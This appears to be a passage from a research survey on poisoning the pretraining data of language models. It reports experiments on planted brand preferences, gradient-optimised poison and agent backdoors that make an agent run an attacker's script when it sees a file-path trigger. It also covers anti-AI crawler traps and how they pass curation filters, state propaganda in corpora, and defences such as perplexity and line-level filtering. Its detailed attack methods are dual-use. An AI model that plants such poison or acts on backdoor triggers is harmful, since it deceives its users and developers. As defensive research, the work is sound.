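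At the highest dose, the poisoned models preferred it about 20 percentage points more often. The effect was still clear at lower doses, and the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the training text. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. At ten times the dose, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This is an after-the-fact comparison of small models, on questions that few other pages discuss.

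Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

The team also tested three formats for the poison. The first labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, which a rule could easily catch. The second used only the letters Q and A, and the third had no labels and read like an ordinary exchange. The table gives the rise in preference at the 0.1% dose, in percentage points.

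| Model size | User and assistant labels, before tuning | Q and A, before | No labels, before | User and assistant labels, after tuning | Q and A, after | No labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 18.2 | 17.7 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
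| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the format made almost no difference. Afterwards, the version without labels had no effect in the two largest models, while the other two versions still had an effect of one to three points. But in the two smallest models, the version without labels kept the largest effect. With 20 test questions for each of three pairs, a difference of two or three points amounts to one or two answers, so the ordering in the larger models could easily be due to chance.

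Part of the fading may also come from how the team tested the models. They questioned each pretrained model in the format of its own poison, and each fine-tuned model in the chat format it learned in fine-tuning. The second test is harder because the model has to carry the preference over to a new format, but it matters more to an attacker because users interact with the fine-tuned model.

### What survives a rewrite

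In some pipelines, such as Nemotron-CC's, poison must also survive rewriting by a language model. Graf and colleagues planted each of the four kinds of poison from Zhang's experiments in more than 250 pages that had passed all the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting almost completely destroyed the poisons that depend on exact strings. Random characters remained in 1.2% of the pages and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. The harmful content of the jailbreak poison remained in 70% of pages, but its trigger in only 6.7%. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%.

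Rewriting pages therefore removes the gibberish poison, which affects models most reliably, but keeps about two-thirds of the claims. The team did not train on the rewritten pages, so it is unknown whether the surviving claims still influence a model. The more varied wording might weaken or strengthen their effect.

### Poison found by optimisation

The poison in *Winter Soldier* is the least natural of all. It was meant as a defense, to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The team picked a secret prompt of random tokens and a random secret response, then looked for other texts that would teach a model to link the two without containing either.

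They searched by comparing gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes a model's parameters. If $\nabla_\theta L^{(s)}$ is the gradient from training on the secret pair and $\nabla_\theta L^{(p)}$ is the gradient from training on the poison, the search maximises

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L^{(s)}, \nabla_\theta L^{(p)}\right),$$

which equals 1 when both push the model the same way. The search adjusts the tokens of the poison step by step and does not care whether they form sentences. One sample includes the words "article discusses, fulfil to a better the way to the authoritative".

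A new 1.4-billion-parameter model learned the secrets with less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned. The team checked whether the correct token was among the 20 the model ranked most likely at each position of a secret response. This happened so often that the probability of it occurring by chance was below one in $10^{55}$. Benchmark scores did not change. The top-20 test is a sensitive one for a dataset owner, but it is weaker than making the model write the response. The team did not put the models through post-training.

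The NVIDIA classifier rejected every one of these poisons, which is an obstacle to getting them into a real corpus, but the team expects that further work could make them harder to notice. For example, the search could also reward text that reads well, though that would leave fewer texts to choose from. It is unknown how much potency the poisons would lose as a result.

### When clean text makes poison stronger

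All the filters described so far evaluate each page on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same poisoned examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and effective in another, depending on the clean examples around them. The experiments fine-tuned language models, mostly Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

In one experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an American name from 1838 that is no longer used. Earlier work had found that training on such answers can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona in general conversation. Qwen3-8B trained only on the poison adopted the persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. The team then added up to 20,000 clean examples, in which other users made the same request and got bird names still in use. The rate for Michael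 rose to 71.9% and stayed low for everyone else.

The team suggests a simple explanation. In the poison, the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned answers. It mostly attributes them to the task, and the behaviour then has no reason to appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In their regression model of this process, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger is

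$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger.

With the team's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In a matching experiment, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model under instructions to speak German. The trained model never answered in German without clean data, but with 100,000 clean lists it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Nothing in the poisoned lists looks German, so no reader or classifier could have found the poison by looking at a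 single example. Unlike the attack with bird names, though, this method requires the attacker's model and the victim's to start from the same parameters, which an outsider cannot arrange when a company pretrains a new model.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and other experiments have found that clean data makes no difference to poison or weakens it. If clean data does strengthen poison in pretraining, it would help most when the poison looks like ordinary text. In the bird experiment, clean data on unrelated tasks had no effect, and the data that most closely matched the poison worked best. A crawl contains very little text resembling random tokens but an enormous amount resembling a product question or a forum answer without the trigger, so the attacker would not have to supply the contrasting examples.

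### Does natural-looking poison work less well?

The experiments hint at a trade-off between how easily poisoned text passes filters and how strongly it affects a model. The most reliable effects came from gibberish and optimised text, which filters and rewriting have a fair chance of removing. The fluent comments that passed Dolma 3's filters in simulation are a type of poison that had almost no effect in the larger fine-tuned models. If natural-looking poison were always weaker, a quality filter would give some protection even though it cannot tell true claims from false ones.

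Most of the evidence for this idea comes from comparing different studies, which differ in much more than how the poison looks. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy because any collapse counts as success, while changing which car it recommends requires a precise shift in what it says. Zhang's four attacks also don't fit the idea. Three used readable English at the same dose, but the jailbreak did not persist through post-training and the other two did.

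A fair test of the idea would change only the form of the text and keep the goal and dose the same. The comment experiment did this with three formats, and its results weakly support the idea in larger models and don't support it in smaller ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

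They targeted an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using a backdoor that made it download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. One set of poisoned documents imitated transcripts of an agent responding to the trigger. The other mentioned the link between trigger and command in passing, in ordinary technical prose such as a changelog, a forum answer or a routine repair note.

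The trigger was either a rare string of characters or a file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The team tried each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the prose poison succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the transcripts on 3.2%. With the rare string, the prose poison succeeded on 10.5% and the transcripts on 0.0%.

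These rates are measured over 32 attempts, so they are higher than a single user would experience. Still, a rate of 92.7% implies that the agent issued the command in at least 8% of single attempts on average, which would be enough for an attacker with many targets. On ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

Hu and colleagues think the transcripts teach a model a way of responding, which clean post-training overwrites with its own conversations. They think the prose teaches it something more like a fact about which action a situation calls for, and that post-training would not correct this if it only shows an agent how to use tools. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the result that the backdoor worked just as well on file paths that had not appeared in the poison.

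After post-training, the effect of the comments shrank as models grew, while the success rate of the prose backdoor rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Differences in the variety of the poisoned text and the goal of the attack may explain this contrast. The agent experiment used about 500,000 documents on thousands of topics in 50 styles, whereas the comment experiment repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At the highest dose, the largest model would have seen each of those texts roughly 25,000 times, which is a good way to teach a model the wording but perhaps not the opinion. Post-training also seldom covers what an agent should do with a particular file path, but it does cover how to answer questions in general, and a preference between two brands shows up only in such answers.

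Transcripts may be fragile because they imitate a format that post-training later teaches. Gibberish doesn't compete with post-training in this way, so the comparison between prose and transcripts refutes the idea that natural-looking poison must be weaker but doesn't show that it is usually stronger.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack, related to Clarke's number lists, that also gets past strong defences applied to the whole dataset and works across model families.

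No one has followed an attack all the way from web page to trained model. In the agent experiment, Hu and colleagues added the prose documents to FineWeb after its filters had run, and did not score them with a quality classifier. The documents read like technical documentation from a capable language model, so they would probably score better than gibberish. The dose was also large. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the rare-string trigger. They did not try a dose that small with the file-path trigger, which had worked about nine times as often at the full dose.

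## Poisoned text from tools already running on the web

In the simulated attacks, researchers wrote the poison themselves and kept it off the live web. Some website owners now serve poison to resist AI companies that copy their pages for training. They run programs that answer AI crawlers with worthless or subtly wrong text. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected the output of three such programs and ran it through copies of four public curation pipelines.

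### Three programs that feed crawlers bad text

Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, is a web service that generates new text or code for every request. Website owners set up their servers to pass requests from AI crawlers to the service and send back its output, so a crawler finds the poison at an ordinary site's address. Most of the text reads like software documentation, and some reads like news. One item reports on a baseball game played by a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros. Another gives advice about a nonexistent version of the programming language Python, 3.20. One piece of code should save a value if there is one and record a blank otherwise, but it does the reverse.

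Nepenthes and Iocaine, which date from January 2025, are crawler traps that serve an endless maze of generated pages to use up a crawler's time and bandwidth. Nepenthes fills its pages with text from a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample of real text. Neighbouring words fit together, but the page as a whole is meaningless. Iocaine's pages have titles, strings of words and links, but no article.

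The team ran a crawler on its own copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site whose pages were the same size and had as many links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the Iocaine trap, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests.

### How much of Poison Fountain's output is wrong

In August 2026 the team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. Three researchers each read 322 of them, about half text and half code, and looked for invented facts, calls to nonexistent software functions, misuse of real functions, and broken logic. Their agreement on which documents were defective was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

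Three people checked each document for errors. By majority vote, 68.0% of the documents had at least one defect (69.6% of the text and 66.5% of the code). Broken logic was the most common defect, and 41.8% of the text documents stated an invented fact. Nearly a third of the documents passed this review.

Language models were much worse at finding the errors. The team gave six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same definitions and examples the researchers had used. Agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The best model gave the same verdict as the researchers on 80% of documents, but calling every document defective would have matched them on 68%. Three of the models came close to the right overall defect rate but flagged the wrong documents. All six did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can notice only by following the whole document.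 None was among the strongest models of 2026, so a larger one might do better, at a higher cost per page.

Searching for known errors would not work either. Each error that the researchers confirmed appeared in only one of the 2,000 documents, because the service writes something new every time. For the same reason, deduplication removes almost none of the output. This variety also makes Poison Fountain a different kind of threat from a backdoor, which needs a few hundred documents that all teach the same association. Training on Poison Fountain's output would instead expose a model to thousands of unrelated mistakes.

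### How the text fares in four pipelines

The team rebuilt the text pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and the code pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code. Each pipeline used its own text extraction, rules and thresholds. The table shows how much of each kind of text got through the pipelines.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
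| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain's text seems to survive FineWeb and C4 more often than raw web pages do, mostly because of language. These pipelines discard pages that aren't in English, and only 28.1% of the raw pages were. Of the raw pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text survived FineWeb much less often than those pages and survived C4 about as often.

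FineWeb's advantage comes mainly from one rule that does not check for errors. The rule requires most words on a page to contain a letter, and it accounts for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain text. Software documentation often breaks the rule because it is full of numbers and symbols, and FineWeb removed real documentation more often than fake documentation. C4 does not have the rule and kept about half of both. The Poison Fountain texts that FineWeb kept were, if anything, worse than the rest. Of the 27 hand-checked texts that it kept, 23 were defective.

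An attacker could avoid this rule by writing about something else. FineWeb kept 13.0% of the Poison Fountain text overall, but only 1.6% of the documentation. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 were documentation. If that proportion holds for the whole set, FineWeb kept about 65% of the other texts, which were mostly invented news. The sample is small, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### Why two DCLM figures seem to conflict

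DCLM's classifier, run on its own, passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, 3.8 times the rate for real English pages. Only 0.1% of the same text passed the full DCLM pipeline.

The classifier scores only text that has passed the pipeline's earlier steps. The rules had probably removed most of the documents that it would have scored highly. The classifier tends to favour code and mathematics over news, and the letter rule does roughly the opposite, so few Poison Fountain texts could pass both.

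The full pipeline also keeps almost nothing from any source. It kept 1.2% of pages from FineWeb, although these had already passed a similar set of rules. It kept about one of 968 Poison Fountain texts (0.1%) and about four of 1,904 raw web pages (0.2%), which is too few to show whether the pipeline treats poison differently from ordinary pages.

A developer who pairs DCLM's classifier with looser rules would get a result closer to the direct score. Nemotron-CC does this by exempting high-scoring pages from its rule-based filters, but no one has run Poison Fountain's output through that pipeline.

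The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's own pages, 1.21 against 1.14. Both averages are far below the usual threshold of 3, so the filter would discard most of both. The share of poison in the filtered corpus depends on how many pages of each kind reach 3, which cannot be worked out from the averages.

### Code with hidden errors passes almost untouched

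The StarCoder2 pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of files taken directly from GitHub and 95.3% of The Stack, a code corpus that its developers had already filtered. Filtering barely reduced the defective share of the code checked by hand, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

The StarCoder2 pipeline removes near-copies, machine-generated files, files with very long lines and files with too few letters and digits. A program with its logic reversed has none of these faults. The poisoned code scored better than real code on some simple measures. It was 99.7% syntactically valid, and only 3.0% of the files tried to load a library that the checker could not find, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack.

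The 93.6% applies only to code uploaded to public repositories, because StarCoder2 was trained on repositories, not web pages. Poison Fountain instead serves its code to web crawlers. A separate program, Slopinator, packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, but the team did not test it because that would have required creating accounts and publishing poisoned code.

### Traps, nonsense and full stops

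Nepenthes produces nonsense that easily passes hand-written rules, because its words come from real prose and have normal lengths and frequencies. DCLM's classifier rejected most of it. The classifier made an even bigger difference with a trap that a blogger built for his own website. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the blogger's archived pages and C4's kept 63.6%. DCLM's classifier was the only step, other than the removal of near-copies, that rejected any of them.

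The classifier rejected about nine in ten Nepenthes pages, but it rejects ordinary English pages at about the same rate, so this is not evidence that it recognises nonsense. When the team ran it directly on Iocaine's output, 89.7% scored above the threshold, 8 times the rate for real English pages. Seo and colleagues also found nonsensical scripts at the top of a similar ranking. In the full pipeline, Iocaine's pages never reached the classifier, because the language filter removed 93.9% of them and the rules removed the rest.

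To find out why the blogger's trap did so well, the team rebuilt its page layout and filled it with Markov text based on 19th-century scientific prose. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of these pages, but 16.4% when the team removed the full stop from the end of each paragraph. Filters check for end punctuation because menus and headings, unlike sentences, rarely have it. Shortening the paragraphs, adding symbols, and removing common words such as "the" each cut survival to below 5%. Raising the number of links on a page from 5 to 60 made no difference under FineWeb, whose extractor discards lists of links, but lowered survival under C4 from 49.2% to 28.6%.

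The subject of the text affected some of these results. C4's blocked-word list rejected about half of the rebuilt pages because the source text discusses sexual selection, and DCLM's classifier rejected all of them in their basic layout. With modern web text in the same layout, 96.7% of the pages survived FineWeb's pipeline. The people who run these traps want to waste a crawler's time, and most have no reason to care about punctuation. An operator who wanted the text to reach a corpus could make these changes in minutes.

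A perplexity filter, which rejects hard-to-predict text, would do better here. After the team stripped out the HTML, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed such a filter. Poison Fountain's text would pass, because it was easier for a small language model to predict than real web pages were. None of the four pipelines uses a perplexity filter.

### Poison from published attacks

The team also tested poison that other researchers had already shown to work. It compared each poisoned document with the clean one from which it was made:

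| Attack | What it targets | Change in survival under the pipelines, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews containing a rare trigger word | a model that labels reviews as positive or negative | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | a model that completes code | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | a chatbot that refuses harmful requests | −5.9 to +6.4 |

For SUDO, poisoned text sometimes survived more often than clean text, because the clean version was a short refusal and the poisoned version was a longer, fluent answer. Only the perplexity filter responded to the trigger word in the reviews, lowering survival by 3.4 points.

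A pipeline such as DCLM's rejects nearly everything, so small differences are easy to get under it, and comparisons using FineWeb, C4 and StarCoder2 are more informative. All three attacks were designed for other stages of training or for smaller specialised models, not to get past a pretraining filter.

### What has already reached the corpora

The CISPA team searched Reddit for addresses where people said they were serving such output, and found eight. Common Crawl had stored output from three of them, making 704 copies of their pages between January and June 2026. These copies contained 564 distinct documents, of which 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. Another 4,353 documents came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no Reddit post had mentioned.

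All of these sites belong to the people who built the tools. The one independent Poison Fountain site that the team found did not appear in Common Crawl. Other sites were missing from the archive because they blocked AI crawlers, refused repeated requests, or relied on the visitor's browser to build their pages, a step Common Crawl skips.

A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters before it enters training data. FineWeb's released data ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only Nepenthes text could have entered it. The team searched two FineWeb snapshots, containing more than 443 million documents, for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had captured. They found one, which includes the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". This matches the pipeline tests, in which FineWeb kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, or about one in 36.

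Fourteen documents with no common message are very unlikely to change a large model. The team trained no models on this output, so its effect is unknown even in larger amounts. The team also had no access to AI companies' private pipelines, which may well include checks that the public ones lack.

### Russian propaganda in web archives

State propaganda is far more plentiful than the output of these tools, but it is hard to tell whether any of it was meant for AI models. The clearest candidate is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in a year, and that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, thinks the network's main purpose is probably to manipulate AI.

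The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages by November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models. It notes that the main English site has a file inviting crawlers and a directory that makes its pages easy to copy, but any site that wants visitors from search engines would have both, so they are weak evidence of intent.

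Common Crawl applies no quality filter, so these counts show only what was available to developers. To test whether propaganda gets into a model's training, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could complete it. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, so DFRLab used older propaganda. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a false story about US laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times.

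The text must have passed Meta's filters in some form, possibly as copies on other websites. The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them. But models usually memorise only text that they have seen many times, so the pages may still have been in the training data.

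In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training data for a multilingual model, compiled a list of 306 web domains linked to the Pravda network. Brandizzi then searched for them in NVIDIA's Nemotron data, apparently Nemotron-CC, which had been through learned quality filters. The search found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part.

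Pages from these sites were 15 times as common in the better-rated text. This is the best apparent evidence that quality filters favour real propaganda, but there are reasons to doubt it. Brandizzi estimated that only about 2.68% of the matching documents he found on the web were hardcore propaganda. If the same share applies to Nemotron's high-quality part, about 600 of its 21,998 matches would qualify. Some of the others may not come from the network. The matches in Common Crawl, which left out English, were 34% Ukrainian and 34% Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have long-established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi also did not measure how ordinary news sites were split between the two parts, and well-edited news from any publisher might show the same 15-fold difference.

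The network could also affect some filters through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles have linked to the network's sites. A developer who builds a classifier from pages that Wikipedia cites, as Meta did for LLaMA, could therefore end up with propaganda among the examples of trustworthy text. A handful of such pages would barely change a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands, though nobody has tested the effect.

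### State media in released corpora

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the released versions of FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the websites of state-run or state-funded news outlets. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing duplicates across snapshots. All had passed rule-based filters and deduplication, but no learned quality filter had been applied. The English part contains 8.26 million pages from Russian state media and 2.35 million from Chinese state media.

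State media here include editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Among English-language state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. If outlets are classified by their 2022 status instead of their 2025 status, the share rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on recent changes such as the reclassification of the US government's own broadcasters.

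The sharp rise after 2024 happened because independent publishers blocked AI crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. Propaganda can therefore take up a larger share of a corpus without its authors doing anything. State media as a whole made up only 0.19% of English web text in 2025, but they matter more in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets.

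A learned quality filter would probably reduce these numbers, because the newer classifiers cut the share of news. But they cut news in general, and Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's filter did not separate reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Such a filter would leave the ratio of controlled to independent outlets roughly unchanged.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched for propaganda by its wording, which also catches copies on other sites. They counted documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, that shared distinctive runs of five words with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.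 CulturaX had already been filtered by language and surface form and stripped of duplicates, but none of these steps checks who wrote a text or why.

Waight and colleagues also gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 extra pretraining on the state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese to political questions were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The researchers note in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that models are more easily swayed by documents that come late in training. The same text scattered through a full training run would therefore probably have a smaller effect.

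The researchers say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect governments to try. The Chinese news was written for Chinese readers, and it entered the corpus because it was free and plentiful. The same is true of most of the state media in FineWeb. Little of this material therefore counts as poison, but a filter that admits it would also admit the same articles from someone trying to change a model.

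Some developers have stopped relying on general filters for this problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a model for 34 European languages filtered Russian-language text especially strictly because of concerns about propaganda. They expect that some propaganda still got through, and acknowledge that the strict filtering may have removed forums and other places where Russians discuss public life in their own words.

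## Tests of defences against poisons that read well

Most available defences began as ways to raise benchmark scores. Few have been tested on poisoned text, and even fewer against an attacker who could adapt to them.

### Combining classifiers and filtering lightly

GneissWeb, the IBM corpus, combines two fastText classifiers, DCLM's and one trained mostly on text written by Mixtral. Emami Gohari and colleagues keep a page if at least one classifier scores it above a threshold and it also passes at least one of two checks on its form. One check is the readability score. The other is the ratio of tokens to characters, which is unusually high or low for abnormal text.

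This rule is lenient because a page can fail one classifier and pass on the other, or fail the readability check and pass on its token ratio. The team chose the rule for its benchmark scores, while needing to keep about 10 trillion tokens, and did not tune it against poison.

Requiring a page to pass both classifiers would be stricter, but it might not protect better against poison. Suppose two classifiers each keep 10% of pages and overlap as little as DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's did in NVIDIA's comparison. About 1.8% of pages then pass both. An attacker who ignores the filters will rarely get a page through, but if the attacker tests drafts against both classifiers and half of the published pages pass, filtering multiplies poison's share of the corpus by about 27.

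Developers can also change what a classifier learns. Gaperon's classifier, whose rating criteria included accuracy, did not noticeably favour leaked exam questions, so changing the criteria can remove a known bias. But that test contained no false statements, and a small model trained to predict ratings cannot look anything up to check a claim.

A lighter filter limits the damage in a different way, by lowering the cap of $1/k$ on enrichment, where $k$ is the fraction of text kept. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from several corpora and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks, which shows what a lighter filter costs:

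| Corpus | Tokens | Share of FineWeb kept | Highest possible enrichment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 100% | 1.0 | 56.3 |
| GneissWeb | 9.8 trillion | 65% | 1.5 | 58.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold lowered to 2 | 5.4 trillion | 36% | 2.8 | 57.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu, usual threshold of 3 | 1.3 trillion | 9% | 11.5 | 58.4 |

GneissWeb matched FineWeb-Edu's score with more than seven times as much text, which fits Nait Saada and colleagues' conclusion that filtering helps mainly by removing bad data. Strict filtering still seems to help with the right classifier, since DCLM's own corpus, built from the top 10% of its pages, scored 61.4. But that corpus started from a different pool of pages, so strictness may not explain the whole three-point gap.

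The cap limits only how much a filter can raise poison's share of the data. A light filter also lets through poison that a strict one would reject.

### Filters that measure how predictable a text is

A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how hard each document is to predict, then discards those farthest from the median. The CISPA tests suggest that the filter stops Nepenthes' garbled pages but lets Poison Fountain's fluent errors through. It would probably also stop optimised poison like *Winter Soldier*'s, which an NVIDIA quality classifier rejected.

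The filter takes a lot of compute. Seo and colleagues needed 216 GPU hours to run it with a 137-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. At that rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take 540,000 GPU hours.

Their cheaper substitute took a quarter of an hour on the same text. It counts how often each token occurs in the corpus, which gives the token a probability $p(x)$, and then computes two numbers for each document $d$:

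$$\mu_d = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in d} \log p(x), \qquad \sigma_d = \operatorname{sd}_{x \in d}\, p(x).$$

Ordinary prose mixes common words such as "the" with rarer words such as "president" in fairly steady proportions. The filter measures the mean and spread of word frequency in each document and drops documents far from the median on either. A page of symbols has an unusual mean, and a bare list of nouns has an unusual spread. When the perplexity filter and the filter based on the mean, $\mu_d$, each discarded the most extreme 10% of documents, nearly half of the discarded documents were the same. Models trained on text from the word-frequency filter, which takes less compute, also did better on average across 20 benchmarks.

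The word-frequency filter ignores word order when it computes $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$, so a paragraph and a scrambled copy of it get identical scores. Nepenthes generates nonsense with word frequencies taken from real prose, so this filter would probably keep many of the pages that a perplexity filter rejects. It may therefore be the worse defence against this kind of text, even though it is the better choice for benchmarks.

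Filtering can also discard good text that happens to be rare. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter that needs less compute treated nearly all of it as noise. Neither filter has been tested against an attacker who adapts, and padding gibberish with ordinary prose would be an obvious way to move a document's numbers back towards the median.

### Judging lines, separating comments and rewriting

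Quality filters usually score whole documents, so a short planted comment can pass because the article above it scores well. Scoring each line separately would remove that protection.

In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) built a filter to clean web text line by line. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or as some kind of junk, and could invent its own labels. The team grouped the junk labels into eight categories, including promotional text, navigation menus, citations and offensive content. A small classifier trained on these categories then scored every line in 15 million documents.

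Removing the worst lines shrank the text by 8% or 25%, depending on the threshold. In runs of about 19,000 steps, models with 124 million parameters trained on the cleaned text took about 6,000 fewer steps to reach the best score of models trained on the original text. The team tested this on only one benchmark, which measures commonsense sentence completion, and had not yet compared its method with removing lines at random.

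Henriksson and colleagues did not test poison, but their categories suggest that their classifier would pass poison that reads well, because none of the categories concerns truth. Among the highest-scoring lines is one in which somebody "loved the way this shirt looked", which is very close to how a planted product recommendation would read. The classifier would catch clumsy advertising in a comment section, but it would rate a friendly opinion in a complete sentence as clean.

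A developer could also separate comments from the article during text extraction, then discard them or hold them to a stricter standard. This would close the route that Graf and colleagues measured, but nobody appears to have tested it. Comment sections made up 8.3% of the tokens in the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and DCLM's classifier rates them above average, so discarding them all would remove a noticeable amount of text that developers currently value. Treating comments separately would also do nothing about poison on pages the attacker owns.

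Rewriting pages with a language model, as Graf and colleagues found, destroys almost all random strings but keeps about two-thirds of product claims.

### Checking whether the text is right

The direct defence against false claims is to check them, and only language models are cheap enough to consider for this at scale. The CISPA team tried six on Poison Fountain, and they did poorly even though most of the documents contained errors. Poison that contains no errors is a harder case.

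Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied such a case in fine-tuning data that the public contributes. The attacker submits ordinary mathematics questions with answers, and adds to each a second exchange in which the prompt asks for a question on some topic and the reply is the same mathematics question. This teaches the model to recite training questions on request, including other people's. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

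They then mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried to find the poisoned ones. They ran each of three anomaly detectors on the prompts alone, the replies alone, and prompts and replies together, flagging roughly the most unusual 2%. A language model also judged whether each example suited the task, answered its prompt, was safe and respected privacy.

Five of these ten configurations found no poison. Three more did no better than chance, including the language model, which caught 4% of the poison. One detector caught 40%, but only 2% of what it flagged was poison, about the same share as in the whole set. The best result came from a detector called CVDD, which caught 39% of the poison when run only on replies, though nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean.

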